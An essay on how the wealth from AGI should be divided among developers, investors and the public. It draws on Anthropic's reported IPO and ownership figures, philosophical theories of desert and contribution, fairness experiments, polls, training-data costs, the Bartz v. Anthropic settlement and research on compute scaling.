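# What AI developers and investors deserve from the wealth created by AGI

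## The claim to a larger share and what it must show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Its owners could sell expert work for little more than the cost of running computers, and the world economy might produce far more than it does today. Under current law, most of the profit would go to the companies that built the systems and the people who financed them. Supporters say developers and investors earned it with their work, talent and capital. Opponents say AGI draws on data, science and infrastructure that many people made, and that everyone shares the danger if it goes wrong.

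The *post-AGI surplus* is the wealth that AGI makes possible beyond what the economy would have produced without it, after the costs of building and running it. This differs from the developers' profit. Suppose an employer replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with an AI system, and pays the system's owner the same $50,000. Running the system costs $5,000, so the owner gains $45,000. If the clerk finds other work worth $30,000, the economy gains $25,000, which is the value of the new work minus the running costs. The other $20,000 of the owner's gain is income the clerk has lost. If competition pushed the price of the system down to $5,000, the surplus would still be $25,000, but the owner would receive none of it.

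A *founding share* is the part of the surplus, or of the assets that yield it, that a person or group holds when a post-AGI economic order begins. Such shares may last, because people without property could no longer catch up in the usual way, by working, saving and buying some. If AGI does most paid work better and more cheaply, income comes mainly from owning things, and people who start with little have little to save from. Suppose one group begins with a tenth of all assets and everyone earns the same return. If everyone also spends the same fraction of their wealth, the group still has a tenth after fifty years. If the group spends so little that its wealth grows by 4 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 1 per cent, it has about a third by then.

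The philosopher John Rawls worried more generally that many separate transactions, each acceptable alone, can compound until some people are too badly off to give meaningful consent to the institutions they live under. He wanted those institutions to keep correcting the distribution, a condition he called background justice. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies this argument to AI systems that help allocate credit and welfare, and the argument fits the ownership of AI at least as well. It also suggests that steady correction can repair an unfair first division, and that even a fair one will not stay fair without it. But correction takes political power, and a sufficiently unequal start could give that power to the people who would lose from correction.

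### What the laboratories are worth

The assets that might become founding shares already have prices. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first major AI laboratory to list on a stock exchange. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 3 December the share price was above $122 and the company was worth close to $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

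OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is still private, and in early December a listing was only a possibility. In September investors were offering to buy in at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company valued itself at $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). It then reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). SpaceX, which owns the laboratory xAI, listed in June and was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, but that valuation also includes rockets and satellites. Google develops its models inside a listed parent, Alphabet, so they have no separate price.

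Published values for Anthropic differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, even at the same first-day closing price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives $1.27 trillion. Dividing the values by the share price shows that one uses about 13 billion shares and the other 18 billion. The larger count probably includes stock options and other shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. The percentages below use 18 billion because a promised share is also a claim on the company's future value.

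None of these figures measures the surplus. A share price reflects what buyers expect shareholders to collect, including any part that comes out of other people's wages, and it leaves out what users gain from cheap services. It is also a bet on future earnings. Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that pace, $2.2 trillion is more than thirty years of revenue, before costs.

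### Who has a claim

Anthropic's seven founders each hold between 237 and 241 million shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, valued each holding at roughly $20 billion at a share price of $85. Together the founders own about 9 per cent of the company but control 50.1 per cent of the shareholder votes. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but the pledge is not legally binding.

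The staff hold more than the founders do. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September. By Cameron's account, they held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, compared with the $83 the public paid, and over 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity. Together these amount to about 16 per cent of the company. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, values this stake at $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee. The holdings are very uneven, with at least 400 early hires having $100 million or more.

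Investors differ mainly in when they invested. The venture firm Sound Ventures put about $435 million into Anthropic, and its stake was worth $7 billion at the listing, about sixteen times as much (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*). Iconiq, which has invested more than $6 billion since 2025, has roughly quadrupled its money. People who bought at the offer price in November saw the shares briefly fall below it, but were up by nearly half two weeks after the listing.

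Chip and cloud companies make money both as suppliers and as owners. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were together worth about $316 billion when the founders' stakes were worth $142 billion. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Anthropic also has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

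The remaining claimants received no shares in return for anything they supplied. Some of them wrote, drew, coded or recorded the material on which developers trained their models. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* lists social media posts, academic work, music, software and health records, as well as the prompts that users type, which developers use to refine the models. Taxpayers paid for research and public infrastructure. Everyone else lives with the results, good or bad. Some of these people will own a little Anthropic stock through funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index, which the company joins on 21 December, but they will have paid for it like any other buyer.

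### The two positions

The developers' case starts from the fact that the published science and the open internet were available to any company or government that wanted to build on them. A few people risked money to do so and found out how to turn the material into something customers willingly pay for. Their gains came through agreements with their employees, suppliers and customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, takes a milder position. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, reports that after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent public stake in the largest AI companies, Altman told him that he agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not that much.

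The collective case starts with how little the developers could have done alone. They built on centuries of language, mathematics and recorded knowledge, often without asking the people who made it, and they exposed everyone to the consequences of success or failure. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who devised the tax behind Sanders's bill, argue that the public is entitled to part-ownership because "without training on troves of our data, the models are worthless."

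That last argument proves less than it seems to, because the models also would not exist without chips or engineers, and chipmakers and engineers could each use the same reasoning to claim all of the wealth. The developers' argument is also incomplete, since an agreement between a company and its customers does not settle what the company owes to people who were not part of that agreement.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. If the starting point is existing property, critics must justify taking anything away, but if it is an equal division, developers must justify every dollar above the average. That average is small. ABC News calculates that $1 trillion divided among everyone on Earth comes to about $122 each. At a valuation of $2.2 trillion, all of Anthropic would be worth about $268 a person, while each founder's stake at the same share price would be worth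 about $29 billion, around a hundred million times as much. A defence of the founders' present holdings has to justify a ratio of that size, which is harder than showing that they should have more than other people.

### Four reasons for paying a developer

The claim "They earned it, and nobody would build anything otherwise" contains two arguments, and the second does not depend on the first. There are at least four separate reasons for letting a developer or investor keep a large share, and each supports a different amount.

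*Desert* is what someone merits because of a fact about them, such as what they did, regardless of what the law grants them. Philosophers call this fact the desert basis, and they disagree about whether it should be contribution, effort, sacrifice or something else. A claim of desert fails if its basis was someone else's doing or the result of luck.

A *legitimate expectation* is a claim to a reward promised under the rules in force, whether or not the claimant deserved it beforehand. A lottery winner has done nothing to merit the prize, but an organiser who refuses to pay it wrongs the winner. The claim covers only what was promised. Company law entitles shareholders to their part of what the company distributes, but it does not guarantee that tax rates will stay the same.

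An *incentive* is a payment that gets people to do what they would not otherwise do. The need for an incentive justifies only the smallest payment that achieves this. Economists call income above that level economic rent, and on this reasoning alone a government could take the rent without changing what people do.

The *general good* is the widest of the four. It supports a larger share for developers if people as a whole do better under that arrangement than under the alternatives. Rawls's difference principle is a stricter version, which requires inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. This judgement depends partly on incentives, but also on how the owners use their wealth and what power it gives them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", in a passage quoted by Fore. If he is right, a payment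 could work as an incentive and still be a mistake because it concentrates too much wealth.

In early 2021 Amodei sought money for his new company, Anthropic, from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped start Skype and had spent years funding work on AI safety. Tallinn invested, and the investment has since made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

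Whether Tallinn deserves the gain depends partly on what counts as the basis for deserving it. He supplied capital when the company was looking for it, which gives him some claim based on contribution. His claim based on effort is much weaker, since backing a company takes little labour compared with building its models. His claim based on legitimate expectation is far more secure. He bought shares under rules that give shareholders the gain, and confiscating those shares would break faith with him even if he had merited nothing. A higher tax on all large gains would not obviously break faith with him.

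The incentive argument applies to future investors, because a government could still influence their decisions by how it treats current ones. No payment now can affect Tallinn's decision to invest years ago. The return needed to attract investment has to be judged from the prospects at the time, not from the investments that succeeded. Sound Ventures' sixteenfold return looks large, but a fund that expects nine of every ten such bets to fail must make ten times its money on the tenth just to break even. An investor who cared partly about safety might have accepted a lower return.

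A larger share could serve or harm the general good. In December 2026 Tallinn called for a halt to AI training, and *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI does not stay under human control. If he is right, large payouts that draw more capital into training, including his own, make everybody worse off. Yet his fortune might do more good in his hands than elsewhere, because he has long paid for safety research.

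An investor who proves that he was legally promised the money has not shown that he deserves it, or that the next investor should get the same terms. People's expectations are a reason to protect the shares they already hold, but they matter much less to the rules for shares not yet issued, and those rules would cover a good deal of any post-AGI surplus.

### The order of judgement

The developers' moral case for a larger share rests mainly on the claim that they deserve it, and testing that claim takes several steps that build on one another. The first is to settle what a reward is for, because long hours are irrelevant if only results count. The next is to identify who supplied what, from private engineering to public science, and how much each contribution added. When the inputs are useless apart, the amounts depend on the method of division. The analysis then has to estimate what would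 have happened anyway, because developers may deserve little even for a large contribution if a rival would have made the same thing a year later. It must also consider the risks, both the money that investors could have lost and the dangers that developers imposed on people who never agreed to them. The choice between capped returns, pledges, public shareholdings and taxes should come last, once it is clear how much the developers' claim supports and against whom it holds.

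## Choosing what developers could deserve a reward for

The claim that someone deserves a reward is incomplete until it includes a reason. Feinberg (1970), in *Justice and Personal Desert*, argued that people can deserve something only because of a characteristic they have or something they have already done. Philosophers now usually treat desert as a relation between a person, a reward and a desert basis, which is the reason the person deserves the reward. "AI developers deserve more" specifies only the people, and leaves open whether they deserve public thanks, a prize, a good salary or a stake like that of each Anthropic founder, about 1.3 per cent of a company worth $2.2 trillion. The same basis may justify some of these rewards but not others.

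Feinberg distinguished deserving something from being eligible for it and from being entitled to it. In a US presidential election, natural-born citizens aged thirty-five or over are eligible, an honest and capable candidate with a good programme deserves to win, and whoever wins a majority of the electoral votes is entitled to the office. He also held that deserving a reward is always a reason to receive it, but not always a conclusive one. A founder could deserve billions of dollars, and a government could still be right to tax most of that money away, for example because it would give one person too much power.

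The basis must also be a fact about the person who claims the reward. Philosophers call this the aboutness principle, and almost nobody disputes it. Mulligan (2018), in *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, gives the example of a student, who cannot deserve a scholarship on the basis of her sister's transcript. The principle is harder to apply to a company whose value depends on chips, data and discoveries that came from elsewhere.

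### Effort, sacrifice and merit

Suppose three people own parts of the same AI company. A founder started it in early 2021 and has shares worth $29 billion. A researcher joined soon after, worked out an important part of the training method and has shares worth $100 million. An investor put $1 million into a fund that bought some of the company's stock, and has not thought about it since.

If the founder has worked eighty hours every week, the shares come to about $1.2 million an hour. A nurse on a forty-hour week works half as long, so effort might justify paying the founder twice as much, or several times as much if the founder's hours were unusually hard. People do not differ enough in how hard they work to justify much more. If rewards depended on effort, the researcher would also deserve no more than a colleague who spent the same years on a method that failed, and the investor, who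 made almost no effort, would deserve almost nothing.

Feinberg thought people could deserve income only for sacrifice. He argued that garbage collectors deserve extra money to make up for unpleasant work that they do through bad luck or lack of opportunity. He reached a conclusion he called startling, that if desert were all that mattered, everyone should be equally well off overall, and extra money should go only to people with greater burdens or needs. The founder may have given up sleep and a safe salary, and the researcher may have left a university post. Those losses are real but limited, and many people would consider the work a privilege. The investor gave up the use of $1 million. At 5 per cent interest, five years of waiting would justify about $276,000, leaving aside the chance of losing the money. Feinberg did not recommend equal incomes, because he thought unequal pay might encourage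 enough useful work to make even the smaller shares larger, but he kept this argument about incentives separate from desert.

Merit, in the sense of ability or good character, is a more natural basis for choosing people than for paying them. Mulligan thinks the best-qualified applicant deserves the job, but a brilliant researcher who does nothing all year has as much ability as one who works. Moral merit is an even worse basis for pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* explains that Rawls objected to the idea that justice is happiness according to virtue, partly because a government would have trouble matching the two. A tax office, for example, could not determine which AI founders had the best motives.

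The philosopher T. M. Scanlon connects desert with attitudes such as admiration and gratitude. On his account, people deserve other kinds of treatment only when these are standard ways of expressing an attitude they deserve. Prizes express such attitudes well, and they need not be large. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind each received a quarter of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, about $250,000, for predicting protein structures with AI, and few people would call the honour inadequate because of the sum.

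### The case for contribution

On the *contribution principle*, people deserve rewards in proportion to the value they add. Contribution is the only one of these bases that could justify anything close to the founders' current holdings, because one person's work can add thousands of times as much value as another's, even though nobody works thousands of times as hard.

The political philosopher David Miller defends a version of this principle in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). Behrle explains the reasoning behind it in a forthcoming critique, *Desert and Economic Interdependence*. An economy exists to benefit the people in it, so a person's contribution is the benefit their work brings to others. A worker's *marginal product* is the output that would be lost if the worker left and was not replaced. Its market value is only a rough measure of that benefit, because poor customers cannot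 pay much for things they badly need. For example, a model that diagnoses disease in poor villages may earn less than one that writes advertisements.

Mulligan's book *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018) builds a theory of justice on contribution. In his article on rents, he says that this basis fits what most people think before studying any theory, and that the alternatives, effort and cost, have conceptual problems. He adds that an ideal market already pays people largely according to their contribution, which is good for the economy apart from being just.

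*Defending the One Percent* (Mankiw, 2013) is the best-known case by an economist that innovators deserve their wealth. Mankiw imagines a society in which everyone has the same income until an entrepreneur invents something that everybody wants to buy for $100. With 100 million customers, the inventor takes in $10 billion. The customers are better off too, since they would not have paid $100 for something they valued less. On Mankiw's "just deserts" view, compensation should match contribution, and taxing such people at 75 or 91 per cent would be wrong even if it discouraged no one from inventing.

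In Mankiw's example, the inventor has no employees and nobody loses income when the product appears. AI developers do have employees, and some workers lose income to AI. An AI owner's gain cannot count as a contribution if it is only income that a replaced worker has lost. Mankiw would also tax people for harms they impose on others, and he does not defend income from political favours. Solow, in *Evening Must-Read*, objected that Mankiw wrote as if the richest 1 per cent were mainly innovators like Steve Jobs. This criticism matters less for AI founders than for the many people who will own AI shares without having invented anything.

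Mulligan accepts a stricter limit: nobody deserves economic rent, which is pay beyond what it takes to get someone to do the work, even when it reflects a genuine contribution. He counts most of the baseball player Clayton Kershaw's $33 million salary as rent, apart from whatever Kershaw needed as a return on years of practice. Similarly, if an AI researcher would work for $1 million a year but receives $20 million, $19 million is rent. If a rival laboratory then offers $19 million, only $1 million counts as rent, because the researcher would now give up $19 million by staying. Bidding between laboratories can therefore remove most of the rent from the calculation even though the researcher does the same work, which suggests comparing the pay with what the researcher could earn outside the AI industry. Mulligan is one of the main defenders of rewarding people for their contribution, but he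 sees no injustice in confiscating rents, so he would let a government take a good deal of what AI pays its developers.

### Undeserved talents and existing rules

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that nobody deserves the talents or the family they were born with. Even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on upbringing. The researcher in the example contributed so much because of a gift for mathematics, good schools and being the right age when language models began to work. Rawls saw no reason to think that people deserve the extra income they get from such undeserved advantages.

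Robert Nozick answered in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the foundations of desert need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". If they had to be, nobody could deserve anything, since every achievement ultimately depends on something unearned. An athlete can deserve a medal even though she did nothing to deserve the lungs that helped her win it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which customers who fall ill after a restaurant serves them spoiled food deserve compensation even though they were not responsible for what happened.

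Nozick's answer shows that unearned talent does not rule out desert altogether, but not that people deserve the full market value of a talent. Nozick did not think his theory needed that second claim. He agreed that people do not deserve their natural assets and defended their property as an entitlement instead, as Babcock explains in an essay on Feinberg's influence among libertarians. Another libertarian, David Schmidtz, thinks people can come to deserve an opportunity after they receive it, by using it well, and that it is often too soon to tell whether they have. If he is right, nobody can yet say whether the founders of AI companies deserve their position.

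Miller and Mulligan accept part of Rawls's objection. Both combine the contribution principle with equality of opportunity, meaning that people with similar talents have similar chances to use them. A rich country with good public schools might come close to this, but the world as a whole does not, and the surplus from AGI would come from the whole world. A gifted child who grew up in a village without electricity, for example, had no realistic chance of joining an AI laboratory in 2021.

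Rawls also offered legitimate expectations as a replacement for prior desert. A society first chooses fair rules, and people then acquire these expectations by doing what the rules reward. On this view, the researcher has a right to the promised shares, but the question of what the researcher deserved before there were any rules has no answer. Mulligan replies that people need an independent idea of desert to write good rules. He imagines an executive whose badly written contract pays him €50 million for a year in which he drinks, neglects his work and bankrupts the company. Mulligan argues that the executive is entitled to the money but does not deserve it.

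Rawls could object that fair institutions would not allow such contracts, so the example does not refute him. But the disagreement matters for founding shares, because a society deciding who should own the assets of a new economic order is still choosing the rules. At that stage, developers and everyone else who contributed can appeal to desert if Mulligan is right, but not if Rawls is.

### Whether owning is a contribution

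Passive investors face a simpler difficulty, which is that they can earn returns without doing any work. In *Desert and Capitalism Again*, Bruenig accepts that personal productivity is a plausible basis for differences in wages but argues that it fails completely for income from capital. He quotes the economist Joan Robinson's statement that "owning capital is not a productive activity". A person in a coma can collect dividends, and the owner of a blind trust does not know where the manager has put the money. Foundations and government funds earn the same returns without being people, and an heir can start to receive them without doing anything.

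The investor can answer that without the money there would have been no computers to train on. That makes the money productive, but Bruenig asks what its owner did. The owner did at least choose not to spend it, and Mulligan's distinction between rent and a genuine return on capital is compatible with rewarding that choice. A landowner who builds roads through a forest deserves a return on them, because nobody would have built them without the prospect of payment, but deserves nothing extra for trees that were already there. By analogy, an AI investor could deserve a return, but only as much as was needed to get them to invest.

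Some investors do much more than wait. A good venture capitalist finds a company that others have overlooked and helps it hire people. Funds usually pay their managers separately for this work, often with about a fifth of the profits. Most of the rest goes to clients who supplied the money and left the decisions to the managers. A person who buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange has a weaker claim than those clients, because the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. Such buyers make it easier for early investors to sell, which helps new companies raise money, but each small buyer contributes little to this.

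Founders are both workers and owners. They received their shares for starting the company, so the original value of the shares may be deserved payment for that work. But a founder who retires will gain as much from the next rise in the share price as one who keeps working, so Bruenig's objection applies to the gains a founder makes after retiring.

### What people only achieve together

Behrle argues against the claim that some workers deserve much more than others because they contribute much more, which Behrle calls the Inegalitarian Contribution Principle. The argument does not rely on talents being undeserved or owners being idle. It begins with a story about a magic house.

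A hundred workers build a house that will multiply whatever they put inside it by a hundred. Each worker brings some of the material, but the house would have been built without any one person's load. Then ninety-nine of them put in one bushel of wheat each, and the last worker, who is more productive, puts in ten, so they end up with 10,900 bushels. Without the last worker they would have had 1,000 fewer, and without any one of the others they would have had 100 fewer. If they pay everyone by marginal product, the last worker gets ten times as much as anyone else.

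Behrle thinks this is too much. Without the house, the last worker's ten bushels would have stayed ten, so 990 of the 1,000 bushels she adds depend on the house. Everyone contributed equally to building it, but nobody's marginal product includes any credit for it, because no individual load was necessary. Behrle suggests that about half the credit for each marginal product should go to the builders as a group. If they share that half equally, the last worker gets about 555 bushels and each of the others about 105, a ratio of roughly five to one. If they instead divide all the gains from cooperating equally, she gets 118 and the others get 109 each.

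Behrle then argues that modern economies resemble the house. Every worker depends on many separate groups whose absence would reduce that worker's marginal product to zero. For an AI researcher, these groups include the people who run the power grid, the people who make advanced chips and everyone whose writing went into the training data. A language model would be useless without anyone's writing to learn from, even though one person's blog makes no measurable difference to it. The size of a researcher's contribution is therefore mostly a fact about other people, so by the aboutness principle the researcher cannot claim all of it.

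The researcher may reply that these people also depend on AI research, so the credit flows both ways. Behrle's response is that the effect of any one worker on the productivity of others is usually small. When all these individual effects are added up, much of an economy's productivity remains unexplained, because people create it only together. Nor does it help to divide that remainder in proportion to the small effects. Suppose ninety-nine workers each made a difference of 0.001 per cent to the house, and the last made a difference of 0.1 per cent. She would then get half of everything for a tiny contribution. (A method called the Shapley value tries to measure contributions in another way, and Behrle doubts that it makes sense for a whole economy.)

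Founders might claim to be exceptions, because a single person sometimes raises the productivity of millions. Behrle answers that a founder would also achieve none of this without the same groups of other workers. A founder could reply that chipmakers and electricians have already received their wages. But market wages reflect at best what each worker adds individually, which leaves out what they do together.

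This argument weakens the developers' claim, but by an uncertain amount. Suppose a founder's $29 billion equaled the founder's marginal product, and ten other groups were just as necessary to producing it. If all eleven had equal credit, the founder would keep about $2.6 billion, plus a share of what others produce. With a hundred other groups, the figure would be about $290 million. Nobody knows how to count the groups, since the power grid could be one group or fifty. The reasoning also applies equally to surgeons and film stars, so it supports sharing large incomes in general more clearly than it supports a special charge on AI.

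### What people reward in experiments

Mankiw and Mulligan both say that rewarding people for their contribution fits ordinary moral intuitions. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, tested what people consider fair by having 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school produce money and then divide it. Each student had 300 kroner, about $50, to invest. A random draw determined whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. The researchers then paired the students, told them what each had invested and earned, and asked both to propose a division of the total. One proposal, chosen at random, decided the payment.

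Suppose one student invested 200 kroner at the high rate and produced 800, while the other invested 100 at the low rate and produced 200. A strict egalitarian would give each of them 500. A libertarian, in the experimenters' terms, would let them keep what they produced. A liberal egalitarian would reward the choice of how much to invest but not the luck of the rate, and would divide the total two to one, or about 667 and 333.

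Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. They inferred these shares with a statistical model, because most students kept more than any of the three ideals would allow. On average, students offered the other person 27 per cent of the total, and 31 per cent of the offers were zero. Even so, fewer than a fifth of these business students seem to have thought it fair to keep gains that came from a better rate of return. Getting a better rate of return is the experiment's closest equivalent to having joined the right laboratory in the right year.

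*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found more varied views in experiments with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Two workers did a job, one of them received all six dollars, and a third person decided whether to redistribute the money, as Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* describes. The source of the inequality, luck or merit, affected these decisions much more than the cost of redistribution did. Rewarding merit but not luck was the most common view in the West, but many countries also had substantial numbers of egalitarians and of people who accept inequality from luck. People across the world also believed that luck matters more than merit in determining who is rich, so someone who wants to reward merit may still doubt that the rich have earned their money.

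These results only partly support Mankiw and Mulligan. Many people reward contribution when it reflects a choice, but fewer do when it reflects luck. Behrle adds that such experiments almost never include production in which people achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts. In the Norwegian study, each student's investment produced its own income, so nobody had to decide who deserved credit for a joint product like an AI model.

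In recent surveys about AI itself, most Americans favour sharing its wealth widely. In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 US adults by Verasight, 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support was 64 per cent when the question mentioned Bernie Sanders, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). In a survey by Just Capital, a US organisation that studies how companies behave, 65 per cent of Americans said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from AI companies' wealth, as did 62 per cent of Republicans. In Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree*, 63 per cent of the public wanted to invest gains from AI in workers, while 72 per cent of corporate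 leaders wanted to put them into research and development and 54 per cent wanted to return them to shareholders.

None of these surveys asked what developers deserve. People may want a share because they fear losing their jobs, or because they would like the money, and still think the founders earned theirs.

### How much, and for how long

Someone can deserve a reward without deserving it forever. Suppose AGI produces a surplus of $10 trillion a year, the surplus grows by 10 per cent a year, and one developer has a permanent right to 1 per cent of it. The developer receives $100 billion in the first year. After thirty years, the payment is about $1.7 trillion a year, and the developer has collected more than $16 trillion. A fixed payment of $100 billion a year would have totalled $3 trillion over the same period.

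Effort and sacrifice cannot justify the other $13 trillion. Both came at the beginning and do not grow afterwards, and the developer's merit does not grow at 10 per cent a year. Interest might increase a debt that society had not yet paid, but the developer has been receiving $100 billion a year or more from the start.

Contribution is the best argument for an increasing payment, because the original invention might remain part of every later system. But the growth would also come from new research, more chips and power stations, and customers who find uses for the systems. The people behind these improvements would have their own claims, and if each of them also received a permanent percentage, the total could eventually exceed 100%. The original contribution may also shrink with time. If other people would have made the same discovery three years later, the developer gave the world three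 years of earlier access, which is a large but finite benefit. A developer who keeps making discoveries can deserve new rewards for them without a permanent share for the first one.

Patents already work this way. An inventor usually has the exclusive right to an invention for twenty years from the application date, and then anyone may use it. Lawmakers chose that limit mainly to balance the incentive to invent against the harm of monopoly, but few people think it gives inventors less than they deserve. Company shares have no time limit, but a shareholder's claim to future dividends rests on legitimate expectation, not on anything the shareholder continues to do.

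Inheritance is even harder to defend as deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a grandfather who leaves his whole fortune to a rich, cruel grandchild instead of a poor, kind one. The cruel grandchild is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. Even a kind heir to an AI fortune would not have built the models, and under the aboutness principle, no one can deserve a reward for a parent's work.

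The better argument for inheritance is that developers who deserve their money may also deserve to give it to whomever they like. This could justify passing on a house or a comfortable income. The argument is much weaker for a share that keeps growing after the developer's death, since the heirs would then receive money that the developer never earned or held. It also conflicts with the equality of opportunity that Miller and Mulligan combine with their principle, especially if people without property can no longer catch up by working.

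Behrle assumes that the dead have no claim to what the economy produces now, so their contributions do not reduce what living workers deserve. This assumption benefits living AI developers, because they need not share their reward with dead mathematicians and engineers. It also implies that after the developers die, their heirs could not keep collecting the reward in their name.

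## Tracing what went into AGI: private work, shared data, science and public money

Rewarding people for what they contributed to AGI requires knowing who contributed what. AGI may depend on methods not yet invented, so the best evidence comes from the language models that companies sell today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names computing power (or compute), algorithms and data as three inputs to their progress. Several groups supplied each of these inputs, on very different terms.

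| Input | Who supplied it | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Text, code and images for training | Millions of writers, programmers and artists | Usually nothing, though some publishers and websites sold licences |
| Published algorithms | Researchers at universities and at companies such as Google | Salaries and recognition, but no fee from other companies that used the methods |
| Basic science and the early internet | Taxpayers, through research grants | Published results, and later tax revenue |
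| Chips, data centres and power | Chipmakers, cloud companies and utilities | Market prices, and in some cases shares |
| The developer's own engineering | Employees and contractors | Pay, and for many employees shares |
| Prompts and ratings | Users | The service, often free |

A supplier who agreed to a price can claim less now than one who received nothing. But the table doesn't assign weights to the inputs, and the evidence for such weights is uneven.

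### What the training data would cost

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write, from scratch, the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that workers write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Under these assumptions, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150.

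Even at these wages, paying people to write the training text would cost at least ten times as much as training the model, for every model in the study. The ratio is about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The people who wrote the text received almost none of this money. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method prices the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, while its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition, not counting printing.

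At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, paying the writers of a 10-trillion-word dataset would cost about $21 billion, or 1 per cent of Anthropic's $2.2 trillion value. At Britannica's rate of about 80 cents a word, it would cost $8 trillion, nearly four times what Anthropic is worth. Whether a leading developer could easily pay the writers, or could pay them at all, therefore depends on the wage used.

Either way, the figure measures labour, which reflects effort better than contribution, because a dull page takes as long to type as a useful one. Developers would also buy less text if they had to pay for every word, and Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that a model can be trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality.

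Developers do pay for some data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, and Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. What developers pay mostly reflects bargaining power. A developer can copy an old web page without asking, but it has to pay an expert to write something new. The expert's work may improve the model more than the web page does, but the difference in pay does not prove it.

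### What the Bartz settlement paid for

Some authors got money after they sued. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and in July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each, before costs and lawyers' fees. That is four times the usual legal minimum of $750. By April, authors and publishers had filed claims for 91.3 per cent of the books.

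The $3,000 per book in the Anthropic settlement is compensation for piracy, not for the book's contribution to an AI model. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that an earlier ruling in the case lets companies train on books they acquire legally. Anthropic could therefore have bought a secondhand copy of each book for a few dollars and owed the author nothing. In the settlement, the authors gave up their claims over past copying and training, but kept any claims over the models' output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

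The settlement also left out many books that were just as useful for training, because it covers only those registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. The judge overruled objections from authors who had not registered their work and from Italian publishers who wanted theirs included. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

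The whole payment is about 0.07 per cent of Anthropic's present value. The legal maximum of $150,000 a book would have come to $72 billion, or about 3 per cent. Even that would have been a penalty for how Anthropic obtained the books and would not measure their share of the company's value.

### Compute, algorithms and engineering

The compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold each year. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effect of compute from other causes of progress. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much scores rose with compute, how much scores rose over time for all developers, and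 how much better some companies did than others with the same compute.

For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The top models' compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that spread through the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Companies' private methods mattered more for small models, where the most efficient developers matched the performance of others that used 61 times as much compute.

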